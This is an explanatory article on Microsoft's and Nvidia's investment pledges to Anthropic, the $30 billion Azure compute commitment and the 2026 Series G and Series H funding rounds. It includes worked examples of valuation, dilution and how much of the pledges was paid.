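# Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes in Anthropic: the November 2025 commitment and the February 2026 Series G round

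## How AI companies are financed by the firms that sell them computing

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in January 2021, including Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write, and carry out tasks such as programming. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), this means the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. The Form S-1 is the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, 2026, before listing on Nasdaq, and it is the source of much of what outsiders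 know about the company's finances.

In November 2025 Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the chip designer Nvidia pledged up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Part of the pledged money arrived in February 2026, in a $30 billion funding round called the Series G. Microsoft and Nvidia joined Amazon and Google as companies that both own shares in Anthropic and sell it chips or cloud computing.

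### Why a model developer needs cash and reserved capacity

Compute is the industry's word for the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. In training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text through a model and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it. Each answer the trained model gives then takes more computation, which engineers call inference. Both training and inference need specialized chips. Claude runs mainly on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

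Amodei said in April 2024 that models at the time cost close to $1 billion to train, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion by 2025 and 2026. His remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition regulators. In a document the staff obtained, one cloud company wrote that the amount of training compute was now the main limit on the quality of results.

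An AI developer pays for much of its computing before its customers pay it. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in the first six months of 2025 Anthropic spent about two dollars on computing and the facilities behind it for every dollar it took in. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that six-month revenue had grown 1,300 percent a year later, to $16.28 billion, which implies revenue of roughly $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025. Anthropic's compute bill for that half was therefore more than $2 billion, and investors had to cover the shortfall, along with salaries and all other expenses. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue exceeded the compute bill. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites the prospectus as showing compute costs of $5.6 billion and revenue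 of $11.6 billion for that quarter.

Even with cash, AI developers cannot get chips immediately. The FTC study cites reports of developers waiting months for servers, and a data center also needs land, permits, power, cooling and networking before it can run. Developers therefore reserve capacity long before they know how much they will sell. This works very well if demand grows faster than the reserved capacity, and Zinner notes that the prospectus credits such growth for the improvement between 2025 and 2026. If demand falls short, developers may still have to pay for what they reserved. Kahn writes that many of Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

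### Rounds, valuations and shares

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to investors, all at about the same time and usually at one price. Slides by the law firm Nutter give an example. A company with 900,000 shares agrees with an investor that it is worth $900,000, or $1 a share. This is the pre-money valuation. The investor pays $100,000 for 100,000 new shares. The company now has 1,000,000 shares and $100,000 more in the bank, so at the round's price it is worth $1,000,000, which is the post-money valuation.

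The investor's share of the company follows directly:

share = money paid ÷ post-money valuation = $100,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 10 percent

Dividing by the pre-money valuation, a common mistake, would give 11.1 percent. Journalists do not always specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, and the difference matters in a round of several billion dollars.

The first investor's 10 percent stake shrinks if the company sells more shares. Suppose the company has prospered and sells 250,000 new shares at $4 each, raising $1 million. The first investor still holds 100,000 shares, but now out of 1,250,000, or 8 percent.

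| | Shares in existence | Price per share | Value of company | First investor's holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any round | 900,000 | $1 | $900,000 | none |
| After the first round | 1,000,000 | $1 | $1,000,000 | 10%, worth $100,000 |
| After the second round | 1,250,000 | $4 | $5,000,000 | 8%, worth $400,000 |

This shrinking is called dilution. In general, a later round multiplies every earlier percentage stake by (1 − new money ÷ new post-money valuation), here 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. An investor who wants to stay at 10 percent has to buy a tenth of the new shares. A diluted stake can still rise in value, as in the example, where it is worth four times as much. Real stakes shrink somewhat faster than the formula implies, because companies also issue shares to employees and lenders. Investors therefore usually calculate ownership from the "fully diluted" share count, which Silicon Legal's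 *Equity Financing Reference Sheet* (2025) defines as all the shares that would exist if every option, warrant and convertible security became common stock.

Investors in private companies generally receive preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares lack. The most important one applies when the company is sold. Ordinary stockholders are paid only after lenders and preferred stockholders have received their money in full, according to the glossary of the SEC (2024), the US securities regulator. Suppose the first investor's $100,000 bought preferred stock, and a buyer later takes the whole company for $400,000. The investor's 10 percent share would be $40,000, but the investor can claim the original $100,000 first. If the price were $5 million, the investor would do better to convert to ordinary shares and collect 10 percent, or $500,000. Some preferred stock entitles its holder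 to 1.5 or 2 times the money invested. Preferred stock usually converts to ordinary shares when a company lists on an exchange, which ends this protection.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. It usually converts at the next funding round, so the lender and the company don't have to agree on what the company is worth today. A lender who put $100,000 into such a note between the two rounds of the example would receive 25,000 shares at the second round's price of $4. Lenders often negotiate a discount for investing early. With a 20 percent discount, the price would be $3.20 and the lender would receive 31,250 shares.

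Notes can also make a company report a loss because its shares have risen in value. If the contract had fixed the conversion price at $1, the note would entitle its holder to 100,000 shares, worth $400,000 after the second round. A company that carries the note at its current value then reports a debt $300,000 larger than before and a loss of the same size, although it has paid no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes a reported loss of about $80 billion at Anthropic to the rising value of the company's notes, and puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at positive $3.9 billion.

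### Pledges, minimum-spend contracts and gigawatts

When an AI deal announcement gives a commitment to invest "up to" a sum, that sum is a maximum. For example, a supplier might pledge up to $10 million to a young company and first pay $4 million at a post-money valuation of $100 million, which buys 4 percent. The other $6 million depends on conditions. If the company meets them after its valuation has risen to $300 million, the $6 million buys only 2 percent. If it never meets them, the supplier pays nothing more. An ownership percentage therefore can't be calculated from the pledge alone, because it also depends on the date and price of each payment. Google's April 2026 pledge of up to $40 billion to Anthropic was structured this way, with $10 billion payable at once and the rest tied to milestones.

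The customer's promise to buy compute can be much firmer. Under a minimum-spend contract, the customer owes a set sum whether or not it uses the capacity. A company that commits to $100 million over five years but uses only $70 million worth still owes the full $100 million. The payments are spread out, however. Anthropic pays Google, Amazon and Microsoft only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The total for a long contract is therefore far larger than any one year's bill. Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10, 2026 lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About 8 percent of that, $70.7 billion, is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.

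Some large compute contracts hardly bind the customer. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but after giving notice Anthropic would owe only about three months of payments, or $3.75 billion.

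Companies often state compute in gigawatts, the electric power that a data center draws. One gigawatt is a billion watts. They use this unit because chips vary too much in speed and price for a chip count to be a useful measure, and because builders often run short of power. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws 2,000 watts, a gigawatt supports 500,000 chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang put the cost of building one gigawatt at $50 billion to $60 billion. Land, power and the building account for $15 billion to $17 billion of this, and the remaining $35 billion or more buys chips, networking and storage, which is the part Nvidia sells. A gigawatt figure describes only size, and a contract for "up to" a gigawatt again sets only a maximum.

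### Why a supplier buys shares in its customer

The best evidence on why a cloud or chip company might invest in Anthropic, instead of just selling to it and leaving the investing to funds, comes from the FTC study. Its staff read internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but withheld which company wrote what. The documents contain nothing about Nvidia or about events after September 2024, and what they show of Microsoft concerns its partnership with OpenAI.

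The partnership agreements required the AI developer to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The FTC staff study called this circular spending, an early version of the criticism that later deals drew as "circular financing." At least one cloud company had said publicly that it kept investments and cloud contracts apart, with separate teams deciding on each, but the FTC staff concluded from company documents that several of the companies may have seen the two as linked. One company listed the developer's large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

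A guaranteed buyer also makes it less risky to build computing capacity. One cloud company reasoned that if its AI partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. That reasoning holds if the partner fails for reasons of its own, but it is much weaker if the partner fails because demand for AI has dropped everywhere, since other buyers would be disappearing too.

Cloud providers also want models to resell. Amazon Web Services sells access to AI models through Bedrock, Google Cloud through Vertex AI, and Microsoft Azure through what is now Foundry. A business that already keeps its data with one of these providers can add a model there without building one or signing up with another supplier. The delivery company DoorDash, for instance, runs a voice assistant on Claude through Bedrock. At least one of the partnerships in the FTC study effectively barred the developer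 from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the investor's cloud.

Suppliers can also profit from the shares themselves. In an interview transcribed by Singju Post, Huang predicted that OpenAI would become a multi-trillion-dollar company and that the return on investing before then would be "fantastic", though he added that Nvidia was under no obligation to invest. Huang has an interest in promoting a large customer, but Amazon's gains on Anthropic support his general point. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's investment of roughly $8 billion had grown to about $74 billion on paper by April 2026. Nvidia had stayed out of the early investments in AI developers, which Huang called a mistake in April 2026, the Miami Herald reported. The developers had needed $5 billion to $10 billion each, more than venture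 capital could supply, so Microsoft backed OpenAI while Google and Amazon backed Anthropic.

Such an investor gives the developer cash and a place in the queue for chips, and FTC staff found discounts much larger than some of those the cloud companies advertise. The drawback is that the big cloud companies also build their own AI models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that help them compete with it.

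### Anthropic before November 2025

On September 2, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced its Series F, which raised $13 billion at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. The investment firm ICONIQ led the round with Fidelity and Lightspeed Venture Partners, all of them financial investors. The round's investors together received 7.1 percent of the company. The Series E had raised $3.5 billion at $61.5 billion in March, according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic raises $13 billion at $183 billion valuation* (2025). Its investors received 5.7 percent, which the Series F diluted to about 5.3 percent, but that stake was worth about $9.7 billion six months after they bought it. Sales help explain the higher valuation. Annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August, a figure that Observatorio Global's *Anthropic raises $13B Series F at $183B post-money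 valuation* repeats. Anthropic's two main backers among the big technology companies were Amazon and Google, which also sold it compute. Neither Nvidia nor Microsoft, whose large AI stake was in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had invested in the company.

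## What Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic agreed in November 2025

On November 18, 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia simultaneously published a joint announcement on their websites (Anthropic, 2025). The three versions are almost identical, and each has fewer than 400 words. The companies made some firm promises and others with only an upper limit, and they left out most of the details an investor would want.

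| Promise | Who promised whom | Wording | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in Anthropic | Nvidia to Anthropic | Ceiling: "up to $10 billion" | Price, payment dates, conditions, voting rights |
| Investment in Anthropic | Microsoft to Anthropic | Ceiling: "up to $5 billion" | Price, payment dates, conditions, voting rights |
| Purchase of Azure compute | Anthropic to Microsoft | Firm: "has committed to purchase $30 billion" | Start date, number of years, what Anthropic owes for unused capacity |
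| Further compute | Anthropic, probably to Microsoft | Ceiling: "up to one gigawatt" | Price, dates |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft and Anthropic to Azure customers | Firm: customers "will be able to access" it | Duration, division of revenue |
| Claude in Microsoft's Copilot products | Microsoft to Anthropic | Firm: "committed to continuing access" | Duration, how much Microsoft would spend |
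| Joint engineering | Nvidia and Anthropic to each other | A shared goal | Staff, budget, targets, deadlines |

### The investment pledges and the $350 billion valuation

Nvidia and Microsoft wrote that they "are committing to invest" but named only a maximum amount. They didn't specify whether they would buy preferred stock or some other security, and they gave no timeline for closing the investments, as Waters (2025) pointed out in *Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic AI Pact* on the day of the announcement.

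Nvidia was more careful in its quarterly report to the US securities regulator. It described an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, "subject to certain closing conditions" that it did not list, and warned that it might not complete the investment on the expected terms, or at all. Such warnings are routine, and the same passage shows that this pledge was firmer than Nvidia's pledge to OpenAI. *The ‘loopification’ of AI is making me dizzy* (Goldman, 2025) says that Nvidia committed in September to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The quarterly report describes that arrangement as a letter of intent with "an opportunity to invest", whereas Nvidia had signed an agreement with Anthropic. Nvidia could also easily afford the Anthropic investment. It generated $22.1 billion of free cash flow in the three months to October 26 (Nvidia, 2025), more than twice the maximum pledged.

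Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025) reported, citing an unnamed person, that the investment would be part of Anthropic's next funding round. If so, the pledges had no final price until Anthropic and the round's investors agreed on one.

None of the three companies gave a valuation for Anthropic in the announcement. CNBC reported about $350 billion, nearly double Anthropic's September valuation of $183 billion. Other outlets repeated the $350 billion figure, including Semafor in *Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia expand funding wheel* (2025).

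At a post-money valuation of $350 billion, the full $15 billion pledged would buy about 4.3 percent of Anthropic, with 2.9 percent going to Nvidia and 1.4 percent to Microsoft. At a valuation of $183 billion, it would have bought 8.2 percent. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026), unnamed people described $350 billion in January 2026 as the value before new money, which would make the stakes slightly smaller.

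### The $30 billion purchase and the gigawatt

Anthropic's promise to buy $30 billion of Azure compute was the firmest financial term in the announcement. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts the next day that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $7 billion in October (Nvidia, *Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). At that rate, $30 billion was more than four years of revenue, so Anthropic was counting on growth. It was projecting annualized revenue of as much as $26 billion for 2026, according to *Microsoft, Nvidia to invest in Anthropic*, a Reuters story carried by Khaleej Times.

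The companies didn't state how many years the $30 billion purchase would cover, so outsiders couldn't work out the yearly bill. Spread evenly, it would be $10 billion a year over three years or $3 billion a year over ten. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether this was a minimum-spend contract.

The one-gigawatt figure is harder to interpret because the companies mentioned it twice. They first wrote that Anthropic would buy the $30 billion of Azure capacity and "contract additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt". A paragraph later, they wrote that Anthropic's compute commitment would "initially be up to one gigawatt" on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. These are two generations of Nvidia machines that combine GPUs with Nvidia's own general-purpose processors.

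Journalists reported different totals. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* reports up to one gigawatt of Azure capacity and a similar amount on Nvidia's chips, or about two gigawatts in all. Capital Brief's *Microsoft, Nvidia invest in Anthropic in USD30b Azure circular tech tie-up* reports a single gigawatt of Nvidia systems and includes it in the $30 billion. A newsletter article, *Anthropic’s Claude becomes the first leading language model available from all three*, also reports a single gigawatt, but in addition to the $30 billion and at an undisclosed price.

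The newsletter's interpretation is probably right. The word "additional" separates the gigawatt from the $30 billion, and the companies opened by describing Claude as running on Azure, "powered by NVIDIA", which suggests one set of machines. The $30 billion in cloud fees is also unlikely to have included a full gigawatt, because it would not cover the $50 billion to $60 billion that Huang estimates a gigawatt costs to build.

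If there was only one set of machines, Microsoft would buy the chips from Nvidia and rent them to Anthropic, which would owe its compute payments to Microsoft. Nvidia would still gain from Anthropic's business. Goldman's summary, that Anthropic buys Nvidia's chips, would then leave out Microsoft's role as the buyer. Kress described the same kind of arrangement for OpenAI, which Nvidia serves through Azure and other clouds.

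Nvidia was inconsistent about whether one gigawatt was the maximum. In its earnings release of November 19, Nvidia wrote that Anthropic was "initially adopting 1 gigawatt", but on the call that day Kress said "up to" one gigawatt. She also told analysts that Nvidia expected to increase production of Rubin systems in the second half of 2026, so Anthropic could not have expected much Rubin capacity before then.

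### Claude in Microsoft's products and the work with Nvidia

Microsoft Foundry customers got access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 4.5. The companies wrote that this made Claude the only frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) on all three of the most prominent cloud services. The models were initially in preview on Foundry, according to the newsletter article.

Microsoft also promised to keep Claude in its Copilot family of AI assistants, which includes GitHub Copilot for programmers and Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work. It was already using Claude in these products before the deal. Microsoft did not commit to spending a specific amount with Anthropic, so there was no public figure to compare with the amount Anthropic had agreed to buy from Microsoft.

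The engineering agreement was the least specific part of the deal. Nvidia and Anthropic agreed to adapt Claude to run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia agreed to take Claude's needs into account when designing future chips. The two companies called it their first "deep technology partnership" but set no target for speed or cost.

Of the three versions of the announcement, only Anthropic's ended by stating that Amazon "remains Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner". Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, had an interest in making this known, while Microsoft and Nvidia had no reason to publicize it. The statement also meant that Anthropic was not moving its main training work to Azure, even though Microsoft had gained a very large customer. Anthropic declined to tell Axios anything more.

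### Two agreements from October

Three weeks before the announcement, Microsoft had loosened its ties with OpenAI, its main AI partner since 2019. Under the new agreement, which Microsoft (2025) published on October 28, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to be OpenAI's compute provider. Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work) alone or with other partners.

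Axios wrote that this revision "opened up the playing field". The timing fits, but the revision can't be the whole explanation, since Microsoft was already offering Claude in Copilot. It clearly reduced how much Microsoft and OpenAI depended on each other. OpenAI could now buy more of its computing from other companies, and it soon signed a deal with Amazon. Microsoft had a reason to find other large customers for Azure and other models to sell.

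OpenAI was still far more important to Microsoft. OpenAI's new Azure commitment was more than eight times the size of Anthropic's, and the most Microsoft had pledged to invest in Anthropic was less than 4 percent of the value of its OpenAI stake.

Anthropic had just made a large agreement with Google. On October 23, it announced in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (2025) that it planned to use up to one million of Google's TPU chips. The company gave no exact price for the expansion, only "tens of billions of dollars." It expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026, while the November announcement gave no such date.

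In less than four weeks, Anthropic had announced plans that could add more than two gigawatts of capacity, on chips from two competing designers. Amazon's Trainium chips gave it a third source. Having three suppliers helped Anthropic bargain over price and meant that a delay at one would do less damage. However, its engineers had to make Claude run well on three kinds of chip.

### What the three chief executives wanted

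Amodei, Huang and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, explained the deal in a joint video, which Nadella posted with a transcript. Nadella wanted more choice of models for Microsoft's customers and another large user of Azure. "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other," he told Amodei and Huang. He added that OpenAI remained "a critical partner", and urged the industry to drop the idea that one company must win everything.

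Amodei planned to use the additional compute to train models and to serve them, including in Microsoft's products, and he described the gigawatt as only a starting point. He also valued Microsoft's standing with large businesses, which were Anthropic's main market too.

Huang, who called the partnership "a dream come true", wanted Claude to run on Nvidia's machines. He hoped Grace Blackwell would make Claude about ten times faster, which would lower the cost of each answer. He also talked at length about Microsoft's sales organization, which he thought would take a competitor decades to build. Businesses that bought Claude through Microsoft would be using Nvidia's chips, so Microsoft's salespeople would in effect be selling for Nvidia too.

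On Nvidia's earnings call the next day, Melius Research analyst Ben Reitzes told Huang there was "a lot of confusion" about how such deals worked and asked for Nvidia's criteria. Huang answered that every investment so far had served to expand the reach of CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. He stressed that Anthropic would be on Nvidia's architecture for the first time, and that Nvidia would also own part of what he expected to be a very successful company. His claim about the architecture went further than the announcement, which described only a first partnership, and the newsletter article, which said Claude had previously run "primarily" on Amazon's or Google's hardware.

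Huang's answer explains why Nvidia might pay to bring in Anthropic as a customer. Anthropic was one of the fastest-growing AI developers, and it had shown that a company could build leading models mostly on chips from Nvidia's competitors. Each further success like that would make Google's and Amazon's chips look safer to Nvidia's other customers.

### First reactions

The favorable reactions were mostly about diversification. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that the main feature of the deal was "to reduce the AI economy's reliance on OpenAI". He thought Microsoft had decided not to depend on one model developer, and that Nvidia, which had depended somewhat on OpenAI's success, was helping to create broader demand. Waters expected businesses to find it easier to switch clouds once they could get Claude on all of them. The analyst Gogia, quoted in *The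 latest Microsoft AI deal highlights tight links in AI supply chain*, agreed that buyers gained options, but warned that suppliers who fund their own largest customers "can blur the real economics" for businesses planning long-term budgets. Others were more critical. Semafor called the deal the latest case of AI firms passing money around in ways that "may appear as value creation". Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) quotes Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group, who sums up investors' question as "Is this demand real?", and then gives the Anthropic deal as an example of what was worrying them. Goldman worried about power concentrating in a few companies, heavy debts, and what would happen to the others if one of them got into trouble, but conceded that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not have come so far without deals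 like this one.

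## How much of the pledge the February 2026 round contained

The Series G set a price for the Microsoft and Nvidia investments, which had been pledged in November without one. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic was raising $10 billion for the round at a valuation of $350 billion. On February 12, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion.

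### Why $350 billion and $380 billion can mean the same share price

Anthropic's share price may not have changed when its reported valuation rose from $350 billion to $380 billion in about a month. Bloomberg Law's unnamed sources had described the $350 billion as the value before new money, while Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) specifies that the $380 billion includes the money raised. The difference is exactly the $30 billion that investors paid in.

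If Anthropic had one billion shares before the round, each would be worth $350 at a $350 billion valuation. To raise $10 billion, the company would sell about 28.6 million new shares and be worth $360 billion afterward. To raise $30 billion, it would sell about 85.7 million and be worth $380 billion. New investors would pay $350 a share either way, but the larger round would dilute existing owners more, because new investors would end up with 7.9 percent of the company instead of 2.8 percent.

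If the sources were mistaken and the $350 billion already included the first $10 billion, the share price rose by about 3 percent before the round closed. Anthropic gave no share price in its announcement, so outsiders can't use it to tell which case is right, but the difference is small.

The pre-money figure is also the one to compare with the previous round, because it covers only shares that already existed. It rose from the Series F's $183 billion to $350 billion, so a September investor's shares were worth about 1.9 times as much, or slightly less if Anthropic had issued shares to employees in between. Comparing $183 billion with $380 billion gives 2.1 times, but that counts the new investors' cash as growth.

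Anthropic's sales had grown faster than its share price. Annualized revenue rose from a little over $5 billion in August to $14 billion in February, so the Series G investors valued the company at about 27 times that revenue, down from about 36 times in September.

### Who led the round

GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the round. D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX co-led. Anthropic named 30 other "significant investors", among them Sequoia Capital, Temasek and funds affiliated with BlackRock. It mentioned Microsoft and Nvidia in a separate sentence at the end of the list, not among the leads, co-leads or significant investors. In its statement on the round, GIC (2026) mentioned the two only as companies that Anthropic works with, alongside Amazon and Google.

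The lead investors usually negotiate the price of a round, and the others accept it. A supplier can afford to overpay for shares in a customer because it earns some of the money back through sales. GIC and Coatue, which led this round, were investing as financial firms and had no chip or cloud contract to win. They did have some interest in a higher price, because it raised the paper value of the Anthropic shares both had bought in 2025. Anthropic didn't say whether Microsoft and Nvidia paid the same price as the other investors, though that is normal within one round. If they did, their interest in selling compute is unlikely to explain the $380 billion valuation.

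### One sentence about the pledges

Anthropic wrote that the round included "a portion of the previously announced investments from Microsoft and NVIDIA". It did not say how large that portion was or how much came from each company.

The sentence does show that some but not all of the pledged money had arrived less than three months after the pledge, and that this money was part of the $30 billion. Adding the $15 billion pledged in November to the $30 billion raised in February, for a total of $45 billion, therefore counts the paid portion twice.

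"A portion" could mean very different amounts. Each company might have paid half of its maximum, or Nvidia might have paid its full $10 billion and Microsoft only part of its $5 billion. Together, the two companies could have provided anything from a very small share of the round to just under half of it. If they paid half of the pledged total, they provided $7.5 billion, a quarter of the round.

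Later press reports don't settle this. Nolan (2026) wrote in June that Microsoft and Nvidia had "committed" $5 billion and $10 billion. The wording leaves out "up to" and isn't evidence that either company had paid the full amount.

The table shows the stakes that different payments would buy at the Series G valuation and at the $965 billion post-money valuation of the next round, the Series H of May 2026.

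| Payment | Share bought at $380 billion | Share bought at $965 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 billion (half of Microsoft's maximum) | 0.66% | 0.26% |
| $5 billion (all of Microsoft's, or half of Nvidia's) | 1.3% | 0.52% |
| $7.5 billion (half of both) | 2.0% | 0.78% |
| $10 billion (all of Nvidia's) | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| $15 billion (all of both) | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Paying later could therefore leave Microsoft with a smaller stake. Suppose it paid half of its pledge in February and the other half at the Series H price. Dilution in the Series H would reduce its first 0.66 percent to about 0.61 percent, and the second payment would add 0.26 percent, for a total of about 0.87 percent. If it had paid the whole $5 billion in February, it would have about 1.2 percent after the same dilution. The delay would have reduced its stake very little if Microsoft had a right to buy its remaining shares at the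 earlier price. The November announcement did not mention such a right or rule it out.

### The $15 billion in the Series H came from others

On May 28, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion Series H. The total included "$15 billion of previously committed investments from hyperscalers, including $5 billion from Amazon". Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers. Because $5 billion came from Amazon, this $15 billion was not the full November pledge, even though the Microsoft and Nvidia maximums add up to the same amount.

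The $15 billion from hyperscalers can't have been the Microsoft and Nvidia pledge. Amazon provided $5 billion of it, and Microsoft and Nvidia had already paid part of their pledge in February, so they had less than $15 billion left to pay. Nvidia is also a chip supplier to hyperscalers, not a hyperscaler itself.

The other $10 billion almost certainly came from Google. According to Nolan, Google committed to pay exactly that amount immediately under its April pledge. Anthropic didn't name Google as the source, and Microsoft is a hyperscaler, so the $10 billion could conceivably include a small Microsoft payment. But then Google's $10 billion would not have fitted within the total. Anthropic also listed neither Microsoft nor Nvidia among the round's investors, although it listed three new "strategic infrastructure partners", the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix.

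### Estimating Microsoft's payment from its profits

Microsoft's own results are the best clue to what it paid. Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment for the quarter ended June 30, 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) describes the gain as unrealized, meaning that Microsoft hadn't sold the shares.

Such gains follow from an accounting rule. A small stake in a private company has no market price, so Microsoft, according to its annual report, generally records such a stake at cost and changes the value only when it can observe a price for similar shares in the same company. The Series H provided a new price for Anthropic shares during the quarter. The size of the gain then depends on how much Microsoft had paid and how far the price had risen:

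gain = money paid × (Series H price ÷ Series G price − 1)

Anthropic's announcements did not give either share price, but the valuations give a good approximation of their ratio. The company was worth $380 billion right after the Series G and $900 billion right before the Series H ($965 billion minus the $65 billion of new money). If the number of shares stayed the same in between, the price rose to 2.37 times its February level, and each dollar invested in February gained $1.37. A gain of $3.2 billion then implies that Microsoft had paid about $2.3 billion.

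Anthropic probably did issue some shares in those months, for example to employees, which would make the price increase smaller and the estimated payment larger. With 4 percent more shares, the estimate becomes $2.5 billion, half of Microsoft's maximum. The $900 billion is also approximate. Forge's *Anthropic stock*, a page on a marketplace for private shares, lists a "Series H-1" of $41.29 billion at $589.01 a share. That is well short of $65 billion, so Anthropic may have sold the rest on different terms.

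SiliconANGLE writes that Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion during the quarter, which would put Microsoft's payment at only about $2.0 billion. However, those figures look like the pre-money values of the two rounds. The first leaves out the shares Anthropic sold in the Series G, including Microsoft's own, so $380 billion is the better starting point.

The calculation also requires the $3.2 billion to be a pre-tax figure, and it seems to be. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports that the gain added 33 cents to earnings per share. Microsoft has about 7.45 billion shares, so this comes to roughly $2.5 billion, about what would remain of $3.2 billion after US corporate tax.

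Microsoft therefore probably paid between $2.3 billion and $2.5 billion at the February price. This estimate is unconfirmed, but it would have to be far off for Microsoft to have paid the full $5 billion. That would have produced a gain of about $6.8 billion, more than twice what Microsoft reported.

The gain doesn't show whether Microsoft had paid the other half by the end of June, because shares bought at around the Series H price would have produced no gain. Microsoft's balance sheet doesn't settle this either. The private stakes it records at adjusted cost grew by $9.5 billion, from $2.9 billion in June 2025 to $12.4 billion a year later. An Anthropic stake that cost $2.4 billion and gained $3.2 billion would account for $5.6 billion of this. The remaining $3.9 billion could include a second payment to Anthropic, or it could consist entirely of stakes in other companies.

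Microsoft reports its investment in OpenAI more precisely. By June 30, 2026, it had paid $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it had committed. Microsoft owns about 25 percent of OpenAI, which makes OpenAI a related party under US accounting rules and requires Microsoft to disclose more. A stake of around 1 percent would not by itself make Anthropic a related party. Microsoft has left part of its OpenAI commitment unpaid for years while the partnership continued, so an unpaid remainder at Anthropic would not necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong.

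### Nvidia's payments

Nvidia's payments are harder to reconstruct. Its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report, puts its investments in private companies and infrastructure funds at $17.5 billion for the year to January 25, 2026. The recipients included AI model makers that buy Nvidia's products directly or through cloud providers. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) gives $1.5 billion for private securities in the year before.

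Anthropic fits the description of a model maker that uses Nvidia's chips through a cloud provider, but so do other developers. The dates also make it less likely that the $17.5 billion includes the Anthropic money. Nvidia's financial year ended 18 days before Anthropic announced the Series G, so a payment made when the round closed would probably fall in the following year. In its February 25 results, Nvidia listed among recent developments that it had "announced an investment" in Anthropic. That wording fits the November pledge as well as it fits a completed purchase.

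Nvidia values its private stakes by the same method as Microsoft, so the Series H should have given it a gain too. On the same assumptions, a $5 billion payment in February would have produced a gain of about $6.8 billion, and a $10 billion payment about $13.7 billion. Outsiders could work out the size of the payment this way only if Nvidia reported the Anthropic gain separately. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its business partners' 2026 SEC filings up to mid-November, and found that Nvidia's only filing to name Anthropic was its November 2025 quarterly report, which predates the Series G.

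In September 2026, *Nvidia may put $10bn into Anthropic's IPO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia might invest $10 billion when Anthropic listed. Nvidia had pledged up to the same amount ten months earlier, but the report concerned a possible new purchase of shares in the offering. It therefore does not show how much of the earlier pledge Nvidia had paid.

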